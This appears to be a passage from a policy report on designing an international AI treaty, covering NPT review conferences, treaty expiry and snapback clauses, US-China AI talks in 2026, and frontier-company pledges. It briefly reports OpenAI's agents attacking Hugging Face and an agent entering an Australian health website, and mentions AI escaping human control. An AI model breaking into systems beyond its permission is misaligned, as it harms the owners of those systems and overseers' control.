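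The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut from the early draft or weakened. That draft had criticised the modernisation and expansion of arsenals, and had called for a successor to New START and a halt to the production of fissile material. It had also stated that the treaty's indefinite extension did not imply a right to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Losing that sentence was probably especially frustrating for governments that had accepted the extension in 1995 on that understanding.

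The final text called for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that it did not ask the five nuclear-weapon states to "negotiate" on disarmament with "urgency", although Article VI already obliges them to negotiate. The non-nuclear states kept a passage supporting the test ban treaty, despite American objections.

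They also lost a chance to question the nuclear powers. Earlier drafts would have required the five to report on their own conduct and discuss the reports with the other parties in every review cycle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the last day, explains that the final draft limited this duty to the next cycle, dropped the words "interactive discussion" and moved the session to a "private plenary", which would probably have shut out civil society. The session would still have been the first fixed occasion of its kind, which many states had wanted for years.

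The draft was not adopted because the United States and Iran could not agree on one paragraph. The United States insisted on the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international safeguards. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward, so neither government had to block it publicly. The United States then proposed adopting only the section on reviews. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected to separating it from the rest of the package. The next conference is in 2031.

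Elbahtimy found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether the diluted draft passed. Their indifference is understandable, because the five had removed most of the standards a reviewer could measure a state against.

An AI treaty would need to put its standards and deadlines in its text, where the leaders could not delete them at the next meeting. It would also need to hold reviews far more often than every five years. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a training limit set at one conference would in effect be about 243 times looser five years later.

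### A rival treaty and the right to leave

Some non-nuclear states looked for a forum that the nuclear powers could not block. The 2010 review conference had expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war, and three international meetings on the subject followed in 2013 and 2014. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. The nuclear powers boycotted the negotiations, and no state with nuclear weapons has signed.

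The nuclear weapons prohibition treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus. Members agreed to set up a way to help victims of nuclear use and testing but did not settle its long-term funding, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. Agreement is easier when the nuclear-armed states are absent. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference, the Arms Control Association, a sympathetic campaign group, told members that their treaty had not put adequate pressure on the nuclear powers. Non-frontier states could adopt a similar ban on superintelligence without the United States or China, but they would probably also struggle to put enough pressure on those two states.

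A dissatisfied state can also threaten to leave the NPT. Article X allows withdrawal on three months' notice if the state decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003. It tested a bomb three years later. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal.

Iran may be the next state to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In September 2026 Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Two months later the head of a parliamentary committee said several bills were ready and awaiting a decision from the leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил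 депутат* (2026). Both outlets belong to governments with an interest in the dispute, and a bill can be a bargaining tool, so neither report shows that Iran will leave.

Other governments take Iran's threat to leave the NPT seriously because Iran has enriched uranium and the skills to use it. The United States and Israel bombed Iran because of those same capabilities. If Saint Lucia threatened to leave over the slow pace of disarmament, the nuclear powers would have little reason to disarm faster.

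### What a threat to end an AI treaty is worth

The same reasoning applies to a vote on whether to extend an AI treaty. Suppose a group of abstaining states can end the treaty by refusing to renew it. A leading state has promised inspections and payments that leave it 20 worse off. If the treaty lapsed, the group would build its own frontier AI with probability *p*. That would leave the leader 60 worse off in lost advantage and the group 40 better off. But the group would also lose guaranteed access to the leader's models, worth 10.

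The leader will keep its promise in order to avoid a lapse only if 60*p* is more than 20, which means the chance *p* must be above one in three. The group will carry out its threat only if 40*p* is more than 10, which means *p* must be above one in four.

| Group's chance of catching up | Leader's expected loss from a lapse | Group's expected gain from a lapse | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 | The leader keeps its promise |
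| 30% | 18 | 12 − 10 = 2 | The group would carry out its threat, but the leader prefers to let the treaty lapse |
| 10% | 6 | 4 − 10 = −6 | The group is bluffing |

The longer the group abstained from building advanced AI, the lower its chance of catching up would probably be. Its researchers would move abroad or do other work, while the leader gained experience, chips and AI systems that speed up its own research. If the treaty expired after ten years, the group's threat to let it lapse would be weakest just when the group could use it. Generous access to models would weaken the threat further, because the group would have more to lose from a lapse.

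The example assumes that the leader mainly fears competition. If it mainly fears accidents and terrorists, the threat to let the treaty lapse could grow stronger over time, since better algorithms would let more countries build dangerous models after a lapse, even if those models were well behind the frontier. The leader might then offer more each year to keep the treaty in force. But the abstaining states would face the same dangers, so it is harder to believe that they would let the treaty end.

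An expiry date may even suit the leader. In the bottom row of the table, the leader would save 20 by letting the treaty lapse and expect to lose only 6. New START allowed just one extension, of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. When the treaty expired, they were free of its limits, and other countries had no vote.

### Finke's plan for ending AI limits

Finke starts from a different problem, how the parties to a limit on training compute should decide when to relax it. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed but that some less advanced states have not. His study surveyed eight earlier treaties or treaty systems, including the NPT, the prohibition treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the agreements on the ozone layer. None specified what the parties would have to achieve before the treaty ended, and most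 only explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy, or whether meeting the condition would mean that the risks were under control
- preservation of sovereignty, meaning that a state could still get out if its view of the risks changed
- verifiability
- precedent in earlier treaties

An expiry condition should above all be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether AI has become safe. Precedent matters least. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedents, but it is inaccurate because it will arrive whether or not AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is a more accurate guide, but experts disagree about how much progress would be enough.

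Finke therefore recommends combining the two. The limits would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

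The plan gives governments time to work out standards that nobody can write today, while the limits are in force. But it depends on governments reaching agreement at the end of the five years. A frontier state that wanted to resume larger training runs could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limits to expire. Finke also warns that developers who expected the limits to expire would spend the last part of the term preparing for it.

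The parties could choose the opposite default, so that the limits stayed in force until they agreed on something else. The Washington Naval Treaty worked roughly this way. It was to continue after 1936 unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice, but the other navies at least had warning. A frontier state would be slower to sign a treaty with this default, which is a drawback because the treaty would depend heavily on its signature.

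### Penalties that don't depend on catching up

The UN Security Council used a default of this kind in 2015, when it lifted sanctions on Iran under the nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

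In an AI treaty, the same clock could start when independent inspectors found that a frontier state had missed a duty. The penalty would take effect unless a council voted to stop it, and the accused state could not block it with a veto. If snapback merely released the other states from their promise to abstain, the leader would lose no more than it does in the table above. If the leader instead forfeited money it had placed in escrow abroad, the penalty would be just as severe however far ahead it was.

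Staged obligations let abstaining states avoid giving up all their leverage at once, as the non-nuclear states did in 1995. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and the treaty acknowledged that their ability to comply would depend on this help. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund in 1990. They could bargain for it because they could otherwise have built large CFC industries. Few abstaining states would have a comparable alternative in AI.

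Under a staged AI treaty, other states would accept each tighter limit only after the leaders had admitted inspectors or made a payment. This would work best in the first few years, while some of the other states could still plausibly build frontier models. But it would be slow, and the uncontrolled development the treaty was supposed to prevent could continue between stages.

Benefits tied to compliance can be adjusted more quickly, since a government can suspend them within days and restore them when the other side complies. In most AI proposals, however, the leaders supply the benefits, so they can punish an abstaining state far more easily than it can punish them. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed is an exception, because other countries would close their markets to the products of a state that failed its review. A leader with a larger AI industry would have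 more foreign sales to lose, so this penalty need not weaken as its lead grows. But by then its customers might lose just as much by going without the products.

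## Would the United States or China accept binding duties?

A penalty clause is useful only if the leading states sign the treaty that contains it. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding international limit on its own frontier AI. Both governments' statements are a poor guide to their actions. The American government restrains its AI companies more than its speeches at the United Nations suggest, while China calls for common international rules but has not accepted any that would restrain its own laboratories.

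### The American record

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In an official statement that year, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

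The United States objects mainly to international authority over AI, not to all cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official thinks countries could usefully coordinate on specific harms.

Trump is ambivalent about slowing down. In May, Fox News asked him whether he and China's president, Xi Jinping, might agree on guardrails. He replied that this was "a little hard" while the two countries were competing, but added that "we want to have some guardrails". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes the interview. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, was blunter in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

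The United States has signed very few international agreements on AI. In 2024 the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which exempts national security, but never sent it to the Senate. The Trump administration refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit, and neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call on AI safety in November 2026.

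The US government has been more active at home. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a "secret, de facto licensing system" for frontier models. Officially, the system is a voluntary framework under an executive order of 2 June. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model, and ten days after the order the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American developers face tighter restrictions in the United States than their Chinese competitors do. This weakens Washington's argument that it can't hold its companies back until China does the same. But other countries can't rely on rules that are secret and that Washington could drop at any time.

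In September, Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive" AI treaty with China, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reports. He cited the nuclear agreement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached in the 1980s. The Senate approved their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to five. But a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Trump could make a less formal agreement with China without the Senate, but a later president could easily abandon it. Senate approval doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last either, as Trump withdrew the United States from the 1987 treaty in 2019.

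### The Chinese record

At a conference in July 2025, China published a 13-point action plan for global AI governance. It proposed risk testing, sharing information about threats, and helping developing countries build computing capacity, with the UN as the main forum. Premier Li Qiang warned at the conference that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, research partnerships and shared open-source models among the organisation's planned benefits.

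Two months later a Chinese vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told a UN meeting that every country has a right to develop AI, with "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits". China's foreign ministry summarises the speech in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). Taken literally, Ma's principle would rule out a treaty under which Kenya gave up frontier AI while China kept it.

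China's nuclear history suggests that it might find an exclusive AI group more acceptable as a founding member. In the 1960s Beijing denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an attempt by the two superpowers to protect their nuclear monopoly, but in 1992 it joined the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state.

On 16 July 2026, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. Eight more joined soon afterwards, and most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The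 organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

This agreement gives China an international institution, but none of these accounts mentions a limit on Chinese developers. CSIS thinks Beijing favours governance through the UN because it could blunt American leadership and win China influence. That is plausible, and the new organisation serves the same purpose, though it could still be useful to Indonesia.

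China also regulates AI at home. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun Xiaobo (2026), the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, points to China's rules on generative AI, a safety framework and a law in preparation. Sun also wants developing countries to have more say in universally accepted international rules. But Beijing and Washington can each change their domestic rules whenever they like.

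### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold talks on AI in Beijing in May. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments' one earlier round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement after the United States complained about misuse of AI and China complained about chip controls.

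After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. China called this an "AI Dialogue". Both governments also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

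The governments used different names for the technology, although Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. More importantly, neither passage limits what either country may build or obliges it to admit inspectors. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, although the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

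Berkowitz points out that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The duty to report nuclear accidents is much more definite. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify any country a serious release of radiation might reach, and to report the time, place and nature of the accident. Both the United States and China joined, though reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remains optional. Under a similar convention for AI, the United States would have had to alert Australia once it learned that OpenAI's agent had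 entered the health website.

The next step was due in November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

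Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the agreement applied to "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

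The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports a broader agreement but does not describe the guardrails.

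If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen statement went further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But both statements are about how armed forces use AI, so either country could honour them and still train more powerful models as fast as it liked. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions a separate round of the AI dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

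MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, had argued for modest talks in which technical experts would share methods without negotiating a deal. The talks would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The Center for American Progress wanted more: the governments would define which threats would justify slowing development and commit to publishing research on how to control AI. The governments created the incident channel it recommended, but announced neither of those commitments. Modest talks are easier to sustain, but they give other states almost nothing to enforce.

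### Which duties might they accept?

The last column of the table is a judgement about the next few years, based on each government's statements and conduct.

| Duty | United States | China | Prospect of a binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Rejects global standards but restricts some releases at home | Calls for common rules and regulates at home | Fair, if limited to a few extreme dangers |
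| Inspection | Has offered no international inspection | Favours voluntary transparency in nuclear matters | Poor |
| Pace limits | Says it can't pause because China won't | Has proposed no limit | Poor |
| Access | Sells to partners and has cut them off | Promotes open models and offers training | Fair for training and older models |
| Money | Has offered no payments for abstention | Offers aid, mostly in kind | Poor |
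| Shared decisions | Rejects international control | Calls for equal decision-making | Poor where laboratories are concerned |

Standards have the best prospects because the two governments share some fears. In May, Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Center for American Progress discusses a social media post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, that proposed "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Standards to prevent AI from helping people make biological weapons would be an obvious place to start, since neither country gains an advantage over the other when a terrorist gets that help.

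Both countries already admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty covers weapons they have given up. China's position on nuclear weapons is probably a better guide to how it would treat AI inspections. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)* (2026) accepts transparency only if it is voluntary, equal and harmless to national security. An AI treaty on those terms would let China decide what inspectors saw. The American government has not published its own framework for frontier models, and people have gone to court to get it released. The government would probably be even less willing to show foreigners how it tests those models.

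Bessent's remark about pausing leaves open what the United States would do if China agreed to pause too. The Center for American Progress suggests asking Beijing whether it would agree to a pause. For now, Washington mainly tries to slow China down. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, it tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

Both governments use access to AI to win partners. China's offer includes 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). If the new organisation's 37 reported members split them evenly, each would get about 135. Beijing could accept a binding commitment of that size. It would find it harder to guarantee access to its best models, since it has drafted export controls on some of them. If the United States guaranteed access to its models, it would give up the power it used against foreign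 users in June.

Neither government has offered to pay other states for abstaining, and their recent behaviour on aid is not encouraging. The United States closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries, but China's contributions remained voluntary because it counts as a developing country. China would probably want similar treatment in an AI fund.

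The new organisation's voting rules will be the first test of China's promise of equal decision-making. China would give up little by letting other members vote on training courses. Letting them vote on whether a company such as DeepSeek could train its next model would be a much larger concession, and China has not offered it in the speeches and statements discussed here.

### The largest arsenal and the largest lead

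In nuclear diplomacy, China insists that the best-armed states have greater duties. At the NPT review conference on 29 April 2026, Sun Xiaobo, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said the countries with the largest arsenals should take the lead in disarmament (Sun 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). He accused the United States, without naming it, of proposing multilateral talks to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and said China had "no interest" in such talks. The Chinese delegation added in committee that deeper cuts by the largest powers would create the conditions for the others to join.

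The American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, took the opposite view. Flatoff and Kimball report him saying that all five nuclear-weapon states have responsibilities under Article VI and that Washington had therefore proposed talks among several powers. China does take part in some discussions. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held a first three-way meeting on 19 November, which produced general language about nuclear risks but no steps for carrying it out.

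Sun applied the principle unevenly. He described the United States as the country with the largest arsenal, although Russia has slightly more warheads. He also criticised the United States at length and urged it to consider Russia's proposal on New START. The principle seems to reflect political rivalry as much as warhead numbers.

The same argument would apply easily to AI. The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China and about seven times as much AI compute. But when Sun spoke about AI in August, he called on all countries to face its risks together and did not single out the United States. The CCTV post came closer to the argument, saying that if Washington wanted to talk about rules, it must first prove that they worked equally well against its own companies. Many observers read the post as a signal of Beijing's terms, though it is not a formal statement of policy.

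China may be reluctant to say outright that the leader in AI has special responsibilities, because that would mean conceding that the United States leads. Its Foreign Ministry describes the two countries as "two leading AI powers". American officials could also turn the argument against China by saying that it has a special responsibility for open-weight models, since its companies supply so many of them.

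China's record in climate talks suggests that it would keep the principle even if it overtook the United States in AI. China has long argued that the countries that caused most of the warming should act first. It kept making this argument after it became the largest annual emitter in the 2000s, emphasizing past emissions and emissions per person. In AI, it could similarly emphasize cumulative compute or compute per person.

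The United States has usually resisted unequal duties when it would carry the heavier ones. After a 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, Congress asked that future treaties not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries without binding developing ones, a group that included China. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted developing countries from its binding limits.

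The treaty Sanders cited required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States, which Washington liked. Both sides had to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union had more, so it destroyed 1,846 while the United States destroyed 846. In AI, setting the same limit for both countries would require larger cuts from the United States. If both were limited to China's present share of the world's compute, the United States would give up about 86 per cent of its own and China would give up nothing. If each gave up the same percentage, the ratio between them would stay the same, which China would resent.

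The United States and China would probably find it easier to accept a rule that applied to AI models rather than to particular countries. Any model above a certain capability would have to pass the same tests, whoever built it. American companies would usually face the tests first because they usually reach new capabilities first. The United States would therefore carry more of the burden without signing a treaty that explicitly assigned it a larger share.

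### Conditions for going further

The CCTV post named two conditions for talks. The first was to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The two governments already disagree on that distinction over chips. Washington defends its chip controls as a security measure, while Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold China back. Agreeing on a definition would probably require one of them to change its position.

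The second condition was that Washington start at home, by investigating American AI companies and making them accept outside audits. It would also have to disclose what the companies' "identification mechanisms" are for, what they cover and which rules they follow. The Center for American Progress thinks most of this has already happened, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because the audits are more than a year away and none of these steps makes the companies' mechanisms public. Washington could require the companies to publish them to test whether Beijing was sincere in the post.

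American officials have been less specific. Bessent implied that the United States could pause only if China stopped too, and Trump wants to keep the American lead. A mutual halt at today's levels could satisfy both men but would suit China less. Before the September summit, the Americans suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. This would place the duty on companies without binding either government.

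Neither government's account of the summits includes a duty to admit international inspectors to its own laboratories, pay states that abstain, give those states votes on frontier training, or eventually surrender national control. The two leaders often talk about reciprocity, but they mean reciprocity with each other. The title of the American account, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is typical. Xiong reports that Xi used the same word for the relationship.

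Neither government has asked other countries to promise not to develop the AI that a treaty would restrict. China defends every country's right to develop AI. The United States relies on controlling chips, which doesn't require other countries' consent, so it doesn't need to offer them anything in return. That could change if better algorithms or foreign chips made the controls less effective, because Washington would then need other countries' promises.

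## Would the frontier companies accept binding duties?

An AI treaty would bind governments, but private companies hold the models, the safety records and most of the expertise that inspectors would need, so a government can promise other states only what it can make those companies do.

The United States met the same problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit privately owned plants. Congress had to pass a law in 1998 to let them in, and if an owner refuses, the inspectors need a warrant. The American chemical industry had nevertheless lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. Members were going to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, which the industry estimated could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. It also had little to give up, since companies could keep making their ordinary products.

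The US government can already force AI companies to do some things, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. But Congress would probably have to pass new laws before the government could let foreign inspectors into a laboratory or make a company pay other states, and the companies could lobby against those laws. A treaty does not strictly need the companies' consent, but it would be much harder to ratify and run without it.

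### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most detailed offer. In his September essay, he says he wants to slow down partly because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, which he attributes to its growing role in building its own successors. His other reason is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He asks every frontier company to act as if that incident had happened to it.

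| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators in every frontier company | Each company | Its own evaluators, whatever other companies do |
| Common safety standards and limits on pace within democracies | Companies together, with help from governments | Nothing until others join |
| Coordination with China and other authoritarian states | Governments | Nothing |

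Anthropic has done its part of the first step by letting in METR's staff, and the essay calls on governments to make the other companies do the same.

In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) cover what a company must check and let others verify. The other two would limit what it may build, through "speed limits" to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development and a slower pace for frontier AI in general. Anthropic has taken some first steps on its own, including the six-week training delay and a pause on the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei hopes to formalise these measures over time, but for now Anthropic can reverse any of them.

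He rejects a halt, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China, and argues that coordinated pacing would preserve the companies' commercial advantage and the American lead.

That last argument is meant to reassure Washington, but it would worry a state considering abstention. Under this plan, the leading country would slow down enough to be safe, stay ahead, and keep denying chips to its rivals. A country such as Indonesia would benefit from safer American laboratories but receive nothing in exchange for giving up its own programme.

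Amodei expects good practice to spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety measures, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the measure. OpenAI soon followed Anthropic on embedded evaluators, though on narrower terms, which gives this theory some support.

### What the other companies say

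Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that Altman has also pushed for government guardrails. But their approval of the essay does not commit their companies to a slower pace.

After meeting President Trump on 29 September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the commitments he and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had just signed were "a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Huang saw "no conflict" between innovation and safety. If that were true, no company would need to slow down for safety. Even Amodei, less than three weeks after his essay, spoke of working together to win the AI race "and win safely". Google's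 Sundar Pichai signed the same commitments, which do not mention the pace of development.

Many of the companies' employees would go further. In a July petition, they called for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, a more definite request than anything their employers have jointly signed. Amodei later borrowed the petition's phrase "pacing the frontier" in his essay. Employees can't commit a company to a treaty, but frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers and have some reason to listen to them.

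### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as two pages long, including a page of signatures. Trump signed it with Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended the summit but did not sign.

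webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the terms. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to make sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

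The weakest point is the audit standard. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a laboratory with lax controls could pass if they worked as designed. The company also chooses its auditor, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or lets anyone outside it stop a release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump suggested that a committee might oversee the industry, without explaining who would sit on it or whether it would have any power. The signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify" the measures in law later. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Washington is considering giving the measures legal force. That seems unlikely to happen soon, because Trump still opposes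 federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

The accord would make a reasonable first draft of a treaty's safety standards, since five American developers have already accepted its outline. But it gives other governments no right to see an audit, and it does not advance the third of Amodei's steps. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at about the time of the signing (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

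### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, some of the same companies made promises alongside foreign governments in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it with six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

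The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, starts from the premise that frontier models cross borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories promise mechanisms for shutting models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

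The call is closer to a reciprocal duty than the White House Accord, because foreign governments are among the parties. If OpenAI kept its promise on alerts, governments might learn of an intrusion sooner than Australia did. The call also shows that American companies will make some promises to other states without Washington's involvement, though Washington could still override them. The words "where appropriate" leave each company to decide when outsiders may test its models.

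### Rivals, investors and courts

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, whereas a limit on every company would leave their ranking roughly unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a commercial reason to prefer a shared limit to slowing down alone. Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which are further behind, would gain from a rule that slowed only the most advanced models, but a rule that slowed every developer equally would make it harder for them to catch up. It is unclear from Musk's favourable comments which kind of rule he would accept.

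Investors give the companies a reason to resist binding duties. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and Karpf notes that it was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A company could hardly reach a market that size without more capable models and customers in most of the world. Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about commercial incentives and concludes that the industry should not regulate itself. That conclusion holds even if Amodei is sincere, because shareholders could press a later chief executive to drop his commitments.

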